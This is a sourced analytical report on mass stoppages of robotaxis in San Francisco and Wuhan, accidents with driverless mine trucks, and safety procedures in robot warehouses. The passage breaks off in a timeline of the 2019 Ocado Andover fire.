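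| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins. It peaks about two hours later and affects about 130,000 customers |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
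| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and return of its cars |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana replies that every car has pulled over or is heading back to base |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

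Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer. Answers usually come promptly, but from about 5 pm they were delayed, and cars waiting at junctions added to traffic jams that the dark signals had already caused. The jams probably led to more requests, since a car stuck behind another stationary car may also need help.

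Waymo did not explain in its filing why the surge began so long after the first signals failed. The sun set at about 5 pm that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, but that is a guess.

Waymo suspended rides nearly five hours after the main outage began. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Waymo also found that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The protocol justifies finishing trips already under way, but it does not explain why the company kept accepting new ones. Refusing new rides at 3 pm, when some of Waymo's own buildings had lost power, would have left fewer cars on the streets two hours later without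 stranding any passengers.

### The effect on emergency services

The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, found that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) includes another fire service account, of a car that entered an area it should have avoided and encroached on a fire scene. A firefighter had to leave other work to deal with the car.

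The hotline failed for much the same reason as the cars. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed hotline answers. An emergency line needs its own staff, because the event that overloads the ordinary queue also makes firefighters call.

Mayor Lurie reached the company's leadership quickly and sent five texts in three hours with the locations of stalled cars. This worked for individual obstructions, but most fire crews can't get a mayor to contact a company's chief executive for them.

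Waymo and the city disagree about how much work the cars made for emergency crews. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said city staff had to move many of them and had become "a default roadside assistance". Waymo's figure is best read as a minimum, since crews who could not reach the company may have moved cars without telling it.

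### Did 1,500 robotaxis stall?

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some later accounts reported these events as a number of cars. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

The 1,593 stops cannot have involved 1,593 different cars, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at any time during those 11 hours, according to the same filing. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) gives an independent estimate of 800 to 1,000 cars for the local fleet. The average across the 829 cars was about 1.9 stops, but some may not have stopped at all. Waymo has not published the number of different cars that stopped, but it cannot exceed 829.

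The stoppage count is also an imperfect measure of disruption. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary, and that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers, both of which would make the count too high. But the count could also hide the worst obstructions, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one.

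In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, while SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals in total. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way.

Waymo's most favourable figure is that its cars successfully crossed over 7,000 dark traffic signals. A car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then crossed would count as a stoppage, but it could also be one of those successful crossings, so the counts of stoppages and crossings can't be combined into a success rate.

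### Why a cautious rule stopped so many cars

In its account of the outage, Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". This practice had worked in smaller outages. A small fleet sends so few requests that they add little to the staff's work.

Suppose each car in a blackout sends one request every 20 minutes. A fleet of 20 cars would send one request a minute, and a fleet of 800 of the same cars, following the same rule, would send 40. If each answer took one minute, the larger fleet would keep 40 people busy. If each took two minutes, it would need 80, more than the 70 or so agents Waymo has on duty for all its cities.

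Waymo probably had enough staff for the day's total work. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a one-minute request, answering them would have taken about 117 hours, and 70 people working from noon to 11 pm provide 770 hours. The trouble must have come from requests that arrived close together, took longer than usual or competed with other work. Waymo described the requests as a "concentrated spike", but it has not published enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

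Poor mobile coverage may also have contributed. Robotics and car industry sources quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* suspected that cars could not reach the remote staff, and a Waymo spokesperson's reply seemed to support this. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow answers only to the volume of requests. If the network was also failing, extra staff would have helped less than the simple calculation suggests.

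Two outside experts drew opposite lessons. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams by crossing without the extra check.

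Riggs's remedy is cheaper and works for a fleet of any size, but it depends on the software being right at junctions where it previously requested confirmation. Cummings's remedy covers emergencies that nobody has programmed for, but a reserve large enough for the worst evening would be idle nearly all year. An operator probably needs to combine the two and be willing to take cars off the road before either falls short.

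### What Waymo changed, and what it would not disclose

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the March hearing that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote assistance when they meet a dark traffic signal. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

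The company also said it had:

- revised how its operations team responds to power cuts
- improved its ability to add staff during major incidents
- given its hotline dispatchers more training

The blackout setting removes the cause of the 20 December backlog, provided somebody applies it in time and to the right area. The alert goes off only after requests have begun to pile up, so a trigger based on the power cut itself would give more warning. Neither change helps much when the cars stop for a reason other than dark signals.

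Waymo was less open about how it would cope with other emergencies. On 9 January it refused to give the commission the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed a timeline and the number of stoppages, though not the number of different cars that had stalled, and reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. At the March hearing its representatives still would not say:

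- how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- how many remote staff it has for each car in operation
- how many extra staff it had hired for surges
- when its capacity to respond would increase

The city's emergency and fire departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software. Cooper said he could not commit to that at the hearing.

The most important omission from the published figures is how long the stops lasted that evening, because a city could tolerate 1,500 stops of two minutes far more easily than 100 stops of an hour. Supervisors also pressed Waymo on its use of agents in the Philippines, but Jain said the agents' location had made no difference. That is plausible if the cars were mainly waiting for a free agent.

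### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm on a Tuesday, Wuhan's police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* cites a traffic police officer who put the number affected at 100 or more. Ifeng's later *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100 cars, some of them on the second and third ring roads.

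Several vehicles behind could not stop in time and hit the stationary cars, according to Ifeng. The police reported no injuries. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, the Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If that is about right, roughly a tenth of the fleet is known to have stalled. Other cars may have stopped without anyone calling the police, or may not have been in service.

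One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes what happened while he waited:

1. The app continued to show his trip as active, and customer service did not answer his repeated calls.
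2. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue".
3. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

Lu could have opened the doors at any time but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. An unlocked door therefore doesn't show that a passenger can get out safely. A car that stops on an elevated road may trap its passenger even if the doors work.

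One passenger got a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call. That passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered, according to Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

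Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. The service returned about four months later, at first in outlying districts with simpler traffic. FintecDaily reported in September that passengers in one of these districts could order a ride but often waited a long time without getting a car.

### What stopped the cars in Wuhan?

The cause of the Wuhan stoppage has not been published. In a preliminary judgement, the police said they suspected a system failure and that the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported on 5 September, more than five months after the stoppage, that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. FintecDaily did not mention any official findings.

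The explanations for the Wuhan stall are all conjecture. The most common is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms triggered a "safe stop". Ifeng's July article presents the lost connection as fact but gives no source.

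The passengers' accounts fit a communications fault only loosely. The automated message and the customer service agent both gave the network as the cause, but this may have been a standard explanation. At least one stalled car could still connect a voice call within seconds, so at least one link was working. A crashed server, a faulty update or an expired security certificate could have stopped the cars just as suddenly, and passengers could not have told the difference.

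Heartbeats and expiring permissions are meant to stop cars that lose their connection, so if these cars did lose theirs, stopping was not in itself a mistake. The serious flaw would be where they stopped. Zhu said affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. To do that, each car must find a safe place and drive there without help from the servers.

A draft Chinese safety standard finished in June points the same way, requiring an automated driving system to rely on its own onboard controls when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. On 18 August, Baidu updated its passenger terms to list network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. The list is too broad to show what happened in March.

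### Too few people or a failed system

Gioino calls San Francisco probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. The results did look similar, but the mechanisms seem to have been different.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger | A power cut that everybody could see | None reported |
| Immediate reason for stopping | Cars waited for answers from overloaded staff | A suspected system failure |
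| Known scale | 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars | About 100 cars |
| Warning before the mass stoppage | Several hours | None reported |
| Cause | Explained by the company | Unpublished as of September 2026 |

An earlier fleet pause would have helped in San Francisco, because the power cut gave Waymo hours to remove cars from the streets. In Wuhan, the cars had already stopped, so a pause command could not have helped, and it might not have reached them. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the cars there had lost contact with the control centre.

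Waymo says its cars were working and connected, at least for the most part, and were waiting for permission to cross. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily suggested instead that both fleets had carried out a built-in safety stop, and described Waymo's cars as halting under a minimal risk policy. Treating Waymo's stall as an equipment failure would lead an operator to buy better hardware when the fault was in a rule and a staffing level.

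In both stoppages, people struggled to reach the operator by phone while its cars stood in the road. Emergency dispatchers in San Francisco waited on hold, and some passengers in Wuhan called repeatedly without an answer. A company can test its software thoroughly and still miss this weakness if it doesn't also test how its phone lines handle a mass stoppage.

### Earlier and later stoppages

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had already faced this problem on a smaller scale. On 28 June 2022, more than a dozen of its cars stopped together at a San Francisco junction and blocked traffic for about two hours. On 11 August 2023, about ten stopped in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed wireless congestion from a music festival several miles away. City records from the period show unexpected stops lasting from minutes to hours, but Cruise did not disclose their duration, according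 to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The company lost its state permit in autumn 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

Apollo Go had earlier trouble in Wuhan. FintecDaily reports that several of its cars stopped in the street and caused congestion in July 2024, and that a map fault led to a suspension of service the following month. Both events were much smaller than the one in March 2026, but they were warnings that a shared fault could stop several cars together.

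Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, about seven months after the blackout. Dozens were stranded in the Presidio district as crowds left a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets, some lose* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said "several" cars were affected. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed, and many people in the area also lost mobile phone service.

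Philip Koopman, the autonomous vehicle safety expert who had criticised Waymo after the blackout, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help and that Waymo's few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. There may be too few assistants, as in San Francisco, and the cars may be unable to reach them, as suspected in Wuhan. No setting for dark traffic signals would have helped. The empty batteries made recovery harder still, because a car without power can't drive away when the road clears.

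The most recent case began with heavy rain on 18 November 2026. Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The service was still paused at 3 pm. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) also reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams.

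Waymo acted much earlier relative to the danger than it had in December, and the reports describe far fewer stranded cars. That suggests its procedures have improved, although a storm forecast gives more notice than a substation fire. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars a flood can trap, but the remaining cars are no better at recognising deep water.

### What the safety records can show

Both companies argue that their cars are much safer than human drivers. Waymo reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Apollo Go's cars had driven over 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel by mid-2026, according to FintecDaily.

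A large fall in serious crashes is a strong argument for robotaxis. Fewer crashes mean fewer injuries every week, while mass stoppages are rare and the two large ones caused no reported deaths. One evening's stoppage in San Francisco is not a good reason to think the city would be safer if human drivers made all of Waymo's trips.

But crash rates leave out the harm from delays, such as when a patient dies because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. Caution can also make crashes less likely but delays more likely, as when a car waits at a dark junction and blocks the road.

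The distance a fleet has driven provides little evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet. Every kilometre is another chance for an ordinary crash, but a power cut that reaches every car in the area counts as a single event. Suppose a fleet has had one mass stoppage in two years. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 80 years to nearly three a year, and driving ten times as far in those two years would not narrow it.

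The rate may not be steady either. Waymo's confirmation rule worked in smaller outages and failed only when the fleet and the outage were both large. A good record with 800 cars in a city gives limited reassurance about 3,000, because a larger fleet can fail in ways that a smaller one cannot. Operators can learn more about these failures from deliberate tests than from more ordinary driving. For example, they could simulate a blackout across the planned fleet or cut the connection to a group of cars on a closed track.

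## What have accidents with driverless mine trucks shown?

The best-documented accidents with driverless haul trucks have killed nobody, and in most of them nothing on the truck had broken. The trucks followed their instructions, but the map did not match the ground, the road was too slippery to brake on, or a lost connection came back at a bad moment. Several happened while a truck was stopping or restarting, so they are relevant to halting a fleet.

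### How a driverless haulage site works

Driverless trucks run inside a closed part of the mine and navigate by a digital map, which staff have to update with new surveys as the pit changes shape. A control room assigns the routes. The system then reserves the next stretch of each truck's route, called its permission line, so that only one truck can use it at a time.

People still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles in the same area. Each vehicle carries a beacon that reports its position, and a screen shows its driver where the trucks are heading. The system projects a safety zone around the vehicle, and a truck brakes if its permission line would cross that zone. The truck then waits in "exception mode", a term used in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) by DMIRS, Western Australia's mining regulator. When the zone clears, the truck can drive on without a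 new command. A vehicle with no beacon needs an escort, because only the truck's own sensors can detect it. People in the area may also carry a portable stop device, as with Caterpillar's system.

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum published a code of practice for sites of this kind in 2015. The code advises mines to control who enters the area, keep crewed machines apart from driverless ones where possible, check survey data, and design systems that shut down safely when a part fails. Most of this is recommended, not required, and a mine may use another method that is at least as safe, although a court can use the code to judge what precautions were reasonable. Meetings with the committee writing ISO 17757, the international standard that requires an all-stop, were meant to keep the two documents consistent.

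The code is overdue for revision. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that Martin Ralph, the state's chief inspector of mines, said his agency was reviewing the code to reflect newer safety law and technology. No new edition seems to have appeared by mid-2026, when the regulator's website still carried the 2015 text. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records that members endorsed a code on road and traffic management at mines, but it does not mention a new one for autonomous machines.

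### One mine's incident records

The most detailed study of everyday incidents is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), by Todd Pascoe of Curtin University, with McGough and Jansz. It covers one Western Australian mine in the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was replacing crewed trucks with driverless ones. The researchers read 1,223 incident reports and found 998 that involved a haul truck, of which 566 involved crewed trucks and 432 driverless ones. Their first search, limited to health and safety, missed many of the driverless incidents because the mine had filed them as financial losses.

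| Main hazards for driverless trucks | Incidents | Share of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or slippery road | 116 | 27% |
| Clean-up machine moving around the loading area | 66 | 15% |
| Rock or earth bank in the road | 47 | 11% |
| Lost communications | 38 | 9% |

In 190 of the 432 incidents, the truck left its assigned lane, often because it lost its network connection, braked immediately and slid. For crewed trucks, the most common hazard was the driver failing to notice something.

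Automation also created new jobs. Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a mine, who described building the virtual map, clearing objects that trucks had detected, and calling trucks in to be loaded. The employees had to improvise in situations the designers had not planned for.

During research for the thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a controller told Pascoe that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average and that the work was "relentless". The quotation appears in a review of mine automation by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. The review also cites a researcher who visited several control rooms and saw controllers work up to six hours and sometimes a whole shift without a break because nobody could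 cover for them. Some robotaxi operations have a similar ratio of vehicles to staff, but a mine controller has to manage all the trucks' work as well as answer their requests.

### A junction that existed only on the map

On a night shift in August 2014, a controller told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart saw the truck turning and tried to get clear, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

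The truck detected the water cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h. At that speed, it would need about 47 metres to stop, given the braking assumed earlier for a loaded haul truck. The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed poor procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system.

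A simple precaution would be to release a new road in the software only after somebody has confirmed that the signs are up. The state's code, published the following year, lists an intersection that exists in the software but not on the ground as one of the risks that mines should consider. After the collision, mines in the state also introduced new software from suppliers that predicts where a crewed vehicle is heading, so that a truck can slow down earlier.

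The map can also omit real obstacles. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, trucks reversed over windrows, the banks of earth that mark an edge, because nobody had surveyed them into the map. The truck's sensors detected the bank at first, but it could look to the technicians as if nothing was in the way, and the truck carried on once somebody overrode the warning. As with the Waymo car at the school bus in Austin, a person's mistake undid the machine's correct reaction.

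### Slippery roads

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. An empty truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and Mining Technology reported that no workers were present.

The rain arrived so suddenly that BHP had not slowed the trucks, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. The code was of little help because its only advice on rain was a general suggestion to stop operations in bad weather.

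The mine should have known that wet roads were dangerous. Pascoe's study of a mine that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as Jimblebar found that wet and slippery roads were the most common hazard for driverless trucks in the years before the collision. A human driver sees a wet road, slows down and warns others by radio. The driverless trucks could not recognise wet roads, so they relied on traction control and on staff noticing the rain in time to draw slow zones on the map.

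Stopping can make a slide worse. In February 2016, a driverless truck lost traction on a road that a water truck had just sprayed. It returned to its lane for about 45 metres, then strayed again, and a stop event made it brake hard. The truck slid about 20 metres and stopped about 4 metres outside its lane. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking is the best response to a slide.

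A command that halts every truck during a storm could therefore send several out of their lanes at once. A network failure could do the same, because it stops the trucks without anyone ordering it. Unless someone is in immediate danger, it is probably safer to slow the whole fleet before halting it.

Slides are still common. For the week ending 1 March 2026, the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) lists 24 incidents, six of them labelled "autonomous". Five of the six were slides, and in one the truck spun halfway round and slid about 75 metres. Other haul trucks also slid that week, including one, not labelled autonomous, that went about 150 metres into the oncoming lane. In late June, a driverless truck slid beside a grader and spun round before hitting an earth bank, according to the Government of British Columbia.

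### When the connection comes back

Losing communications stops a driverless truck, but two accidents happened after the connection returned.

In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia was reversing when the wi-fi failed, and it stopped. When the wi-fi came back, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree and conclude that some kind of communications error occurred between the truck and the control room. Their reading is more convincing, because a system that detects an obstacle and then drives into it has failed in some way, even if each part worked. They add that the result could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

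The accident at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland came closer to hurting someone. When communications failed, the operator of a crewed excavator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications came back while the operator was returning to the cab. A driverless truck that had already lined up to be loaded began to reverse, and the operator could not move the excavator's boom out of the way in time. The truck damaged the excavator, but nobody was injured, Australia's Mining Monthly reported. The state's mines inspectorate told mines to review how they restart trucks after an outage, and its chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects.

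Something similar happened when the two trucks drove off as operators tried to board them after a communications failure. A truck that stops because it lost its connection may be able to restart without the deliberate reset and separate restart command that an emergency stop requires, so people on the ground can think it is shut down when it is only paused.

Mines could require somebody to confirm that the way is clear before each truck moves again. But if a brief dropout stopped 78 trucks, the number Roy Hill runs, and each check took a minute, one controller would need 78 minutes to restart them all. A mine might reasonably check only trucks that are about to reverse or are near people, a rule that would have covered both accidents.

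### Crewed vehicles among driverless trucks

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also reviewed 53 short incident summaries that Western Australia's regulator had published between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type of incident, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made it brake. This happened 18 times, and in seven of those the two vehicles collided. Another ten incidents involved loss of traction on wet roads.

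The screens in crewed vehicles did not always help, and they could distract drivers from the road. One water cart driver misread a truck's position on the display at night. A light vehicle's driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck turned towards the vehicle. Another driver was looking at a screen between the front seats and could not see the road.

Trusting the trucks too much can also be dangerous. One light vehicle crossed an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck, and its driver neither stopped nor reported it. The reviewers suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to brake. Relying on that would usually work, but it could be fatal on a wet road.

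The safety zones depend on every vehicle reporting its position. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stationary driverless truck to drive it by hand, but its beacon was not yet fully working. The worker drove into the path of a passing driverless truck and the two made contact, even though every component had worked as its designers intended.

Closed areas also have gaps. British Columbia's reports include an unauthorised vehicle that entered a driverless zone without the required protection in early 2026, and a maintenance worker who boarded a driverless truck without it in December 2025. New South Wales has made collisions in driverless operations a priority for its inspections. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls for inspectors to check:

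- the layout and construction of the mine
- separation of people from vehicles
- collision avoidance technology
- autonomous systems that suit the job
- isolation of machines from their energy sources

### Do driverless trucks make mines safer?

Driverless trucks almost certainly reduce injuries to truck drivers. In Pascoe's study, drivers were injured in 136 incidents with crewed trucks. Many of these injuries were to backs, shoulders and necks, from rough roads, heavy loading and long hours in the seat. Driverless trucks were linked to three injuries, all to technicians. Crewed trucks drove more hours, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. The mining company Rio Tinto has also reported about a tenth as many collision near misses at its driverless sites as at its crewed ones, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.

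The evidence on incidents overall is much weaker. Pascoe and colleagues report 968 incidents per million hours for crewed trucks and 866 for driverless ones. A gap that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the true rates were equal.

The paper's rates are also inconsistent. It gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for both kinds of truck, but its yearly rates for the whole site range from 51 to 858. An average cannot be higher than every figure that goes into it, so at least some of the hours must be wrong or cover different things. This casts doubt on the fall of more than 90% in the site's incident rate, which the later review cites as evidence for automation. The injury counts are more reliable because they do not depend on the hours.

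Most public records omit the hours the trucks worked, and the weekly reports don't list the number of trucks either. If British Columbia had 30 driverless trucks, each running 20 hours a day, five slides in a week would mean about 1,190 per million truck-hours. With 100 trucks, the rate would be about 357. The reports therefore show what kinds of accident happen, but not whether driverless trucks slide more often than crewed ones.

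Differences in recording make comparison even harder. A driverless system can log every departure from a lane, while a human driver who drifts and corrects may never report it, which would make driverless trucks look worse. Filing their incidents as financial losses would have the opposite effect.

Companies and workers may also disagree about what counts as danger. At BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile, a union said that a driverless truck had collided with a mechanical shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. According to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that nobody had been exposed in the collision. The union's leader pointed out that people still maintain roads in the area. Both can be right, because an accident can hurt nobody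 and still reveal, as the one at Goonyella did, a fault that would injure someone on another day.

### Why a mine is easier to stop than a city

A mine operator controls who enters the mine. Fortescue, for example, admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained people to its driverless areas, so when the trucks stop, the people around them should know what is happening and whom to call. A robotaxi may stop in front of a cyclist, a tourist or a fire crew, none of whom its operator has trained.

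One company also runs the trucks, the roads, the map and often the network at a mine, so it can close a ramp or suspend all haulage without anyone else's agreement. After the Jimblebar collision, driverless operations stopped while an investigation began. In 2014, another mine suspended its whole driverless fleet after one truck climbed a windrow, apparently because someone on board had accidentally switched it to manual. Waymo can suspend its service too, but its cars share the streets with city agencies, police and other drivers, so it cannot clear a road by itself.

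Controlled access also makes it safer to leave machines where they stop. But the operator still has to know the conditions in the mine, which is getting harder as companies move controllers off site. Some of Western Australia's trucks have controllers in Perth, hundreds of kilometres away. These controllers can halt a fleet but depend on people in the pit to report that a ramp is wet. The state's code does not apply to remote operations centres.

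## What have failures in robot warehouses shown?

Warehouse robots are fairly easy to halt because they run slowly on a level surface, and their operator controls the site even more closely than a mine operator does. Letting people in among them safely is harder, and halting the robots does not put out a fire. The most detailed public evidence comes from two fires at warehouses run by Ocado, a British online grocer.

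### Robot-only floors and shared aisles

On a robot-only floor, robots work on a grid or behind a fence, and people enter only by a set procedure. Amazon's Hercules robots follow a grid, lift whole shelf units and bring them to workers, according to BTW Media. Each can lift about 567 kg, as Huxiu notes, so a collision with a person could be serious. In the other main layout, robots and people share aisles. Amazon designed its newer Proteus robots to work this way.

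How robots should be stopped depends on the warehouse's layout. On a robot-only floor, the system usually closes a zone before somebody steps into it, while robots elsewhere keep working. In a shared aisle a person may appear anywhere, so each robot has to detect people and slow down or halt by itself, as driverless trucks under ISO 3691-4 do. Halting one robot in an aisle disrupts little work, but one robot with a faulty sensor can hurt someone. On a robot-only floor, the greater danger is a mistake in the control system's record of which zones are closed, because that mistake could send any number of robots towards a worker.

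*Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) reports that Proteus now takes instructions in plain language. This is convenient for assigning work but unsuitable for an emergency stop, because software would have to interpret the instruction first.

Amazon's latest official count, from October 2026, is over a million robots. Koetsier (2026), a journalist, loosely estimates in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* that the total may be as high as 1.5 million. BTW Media puts the robots in more than 300 facilities, an average of roughly 3,300 per facility, which is about the size of Waymo's whole fleet in early 2026.

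### How a person enters a robot-only floor

Suppose a box falls off a shelf unit in the middle of the floor. A safe entry to collect it has six steps:

1. The worker asks the control system to close the part of the floor around the box.
2. The system stops sending robots there, and any robot already inside drives out or halts.
3. The system confirms that every robot in the zone has halted and that no other robot can enter. It treats a robot that has not replied as still moving.
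4. The worker goes in and picks up the box while the zone stays closed.
5. The worker leaves and checks that nobody else is inside.
6. The worker releases the zone, and the system routes robots through it again.

When two people are inside a zone, the first to leave could reopen it to robots while the other is still inside. Giving each person a separate lock on the zone prevents this, as it does when several technicians isolate the same machine.

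Amazon has published part of its procedure for entering the robot floor. It says that 25 to 30 people per shift at one Californian warehouse wear a "robotics tech vest". A technician who needs to fetch a fallen item uses the vest to activate an access path, then walks onto the floor. Robots slow down or change route to avoid the area, and stop if they get too close. The account omits how the technician knows that the path is safe to enter and how the floor returns to normal afterwards.

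Amazon's robotics vice-president, Brad Porter, told TechCrunch that before the vest, workers marked out the grid cells where they would be working. TechCrunch reported that the vest had reached more than 25 sites in about a year. Marked cells stay closed even if the worker's equipment breaks, but they do not protect a worker who strays outside them. The vest protects the area around the worker as they move and closes less of the floor, but it has to keep transmitting. If its battery died, a robot relying on the signal alone would not detect the worker. A safe design would halt nearby robots when the signal disappears, like the heartbeat on a single machine. The robots' own obstacle detection gives some further protection.

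### Andover, February 2019

Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots ran along the top and picked up goods stored underneath. Most of the times in this account come from Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), which draws on Ocado's camera footage, but the time of the alert comes from Insurance Journal (2019).

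| Time on 5 February | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:41 am | Electrical arcing starts a fire as a robot charges |
| 2:15 am | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detection system has missed |
| 2:26 am | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon after | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| 2:34 am | The fire service receives the alert |

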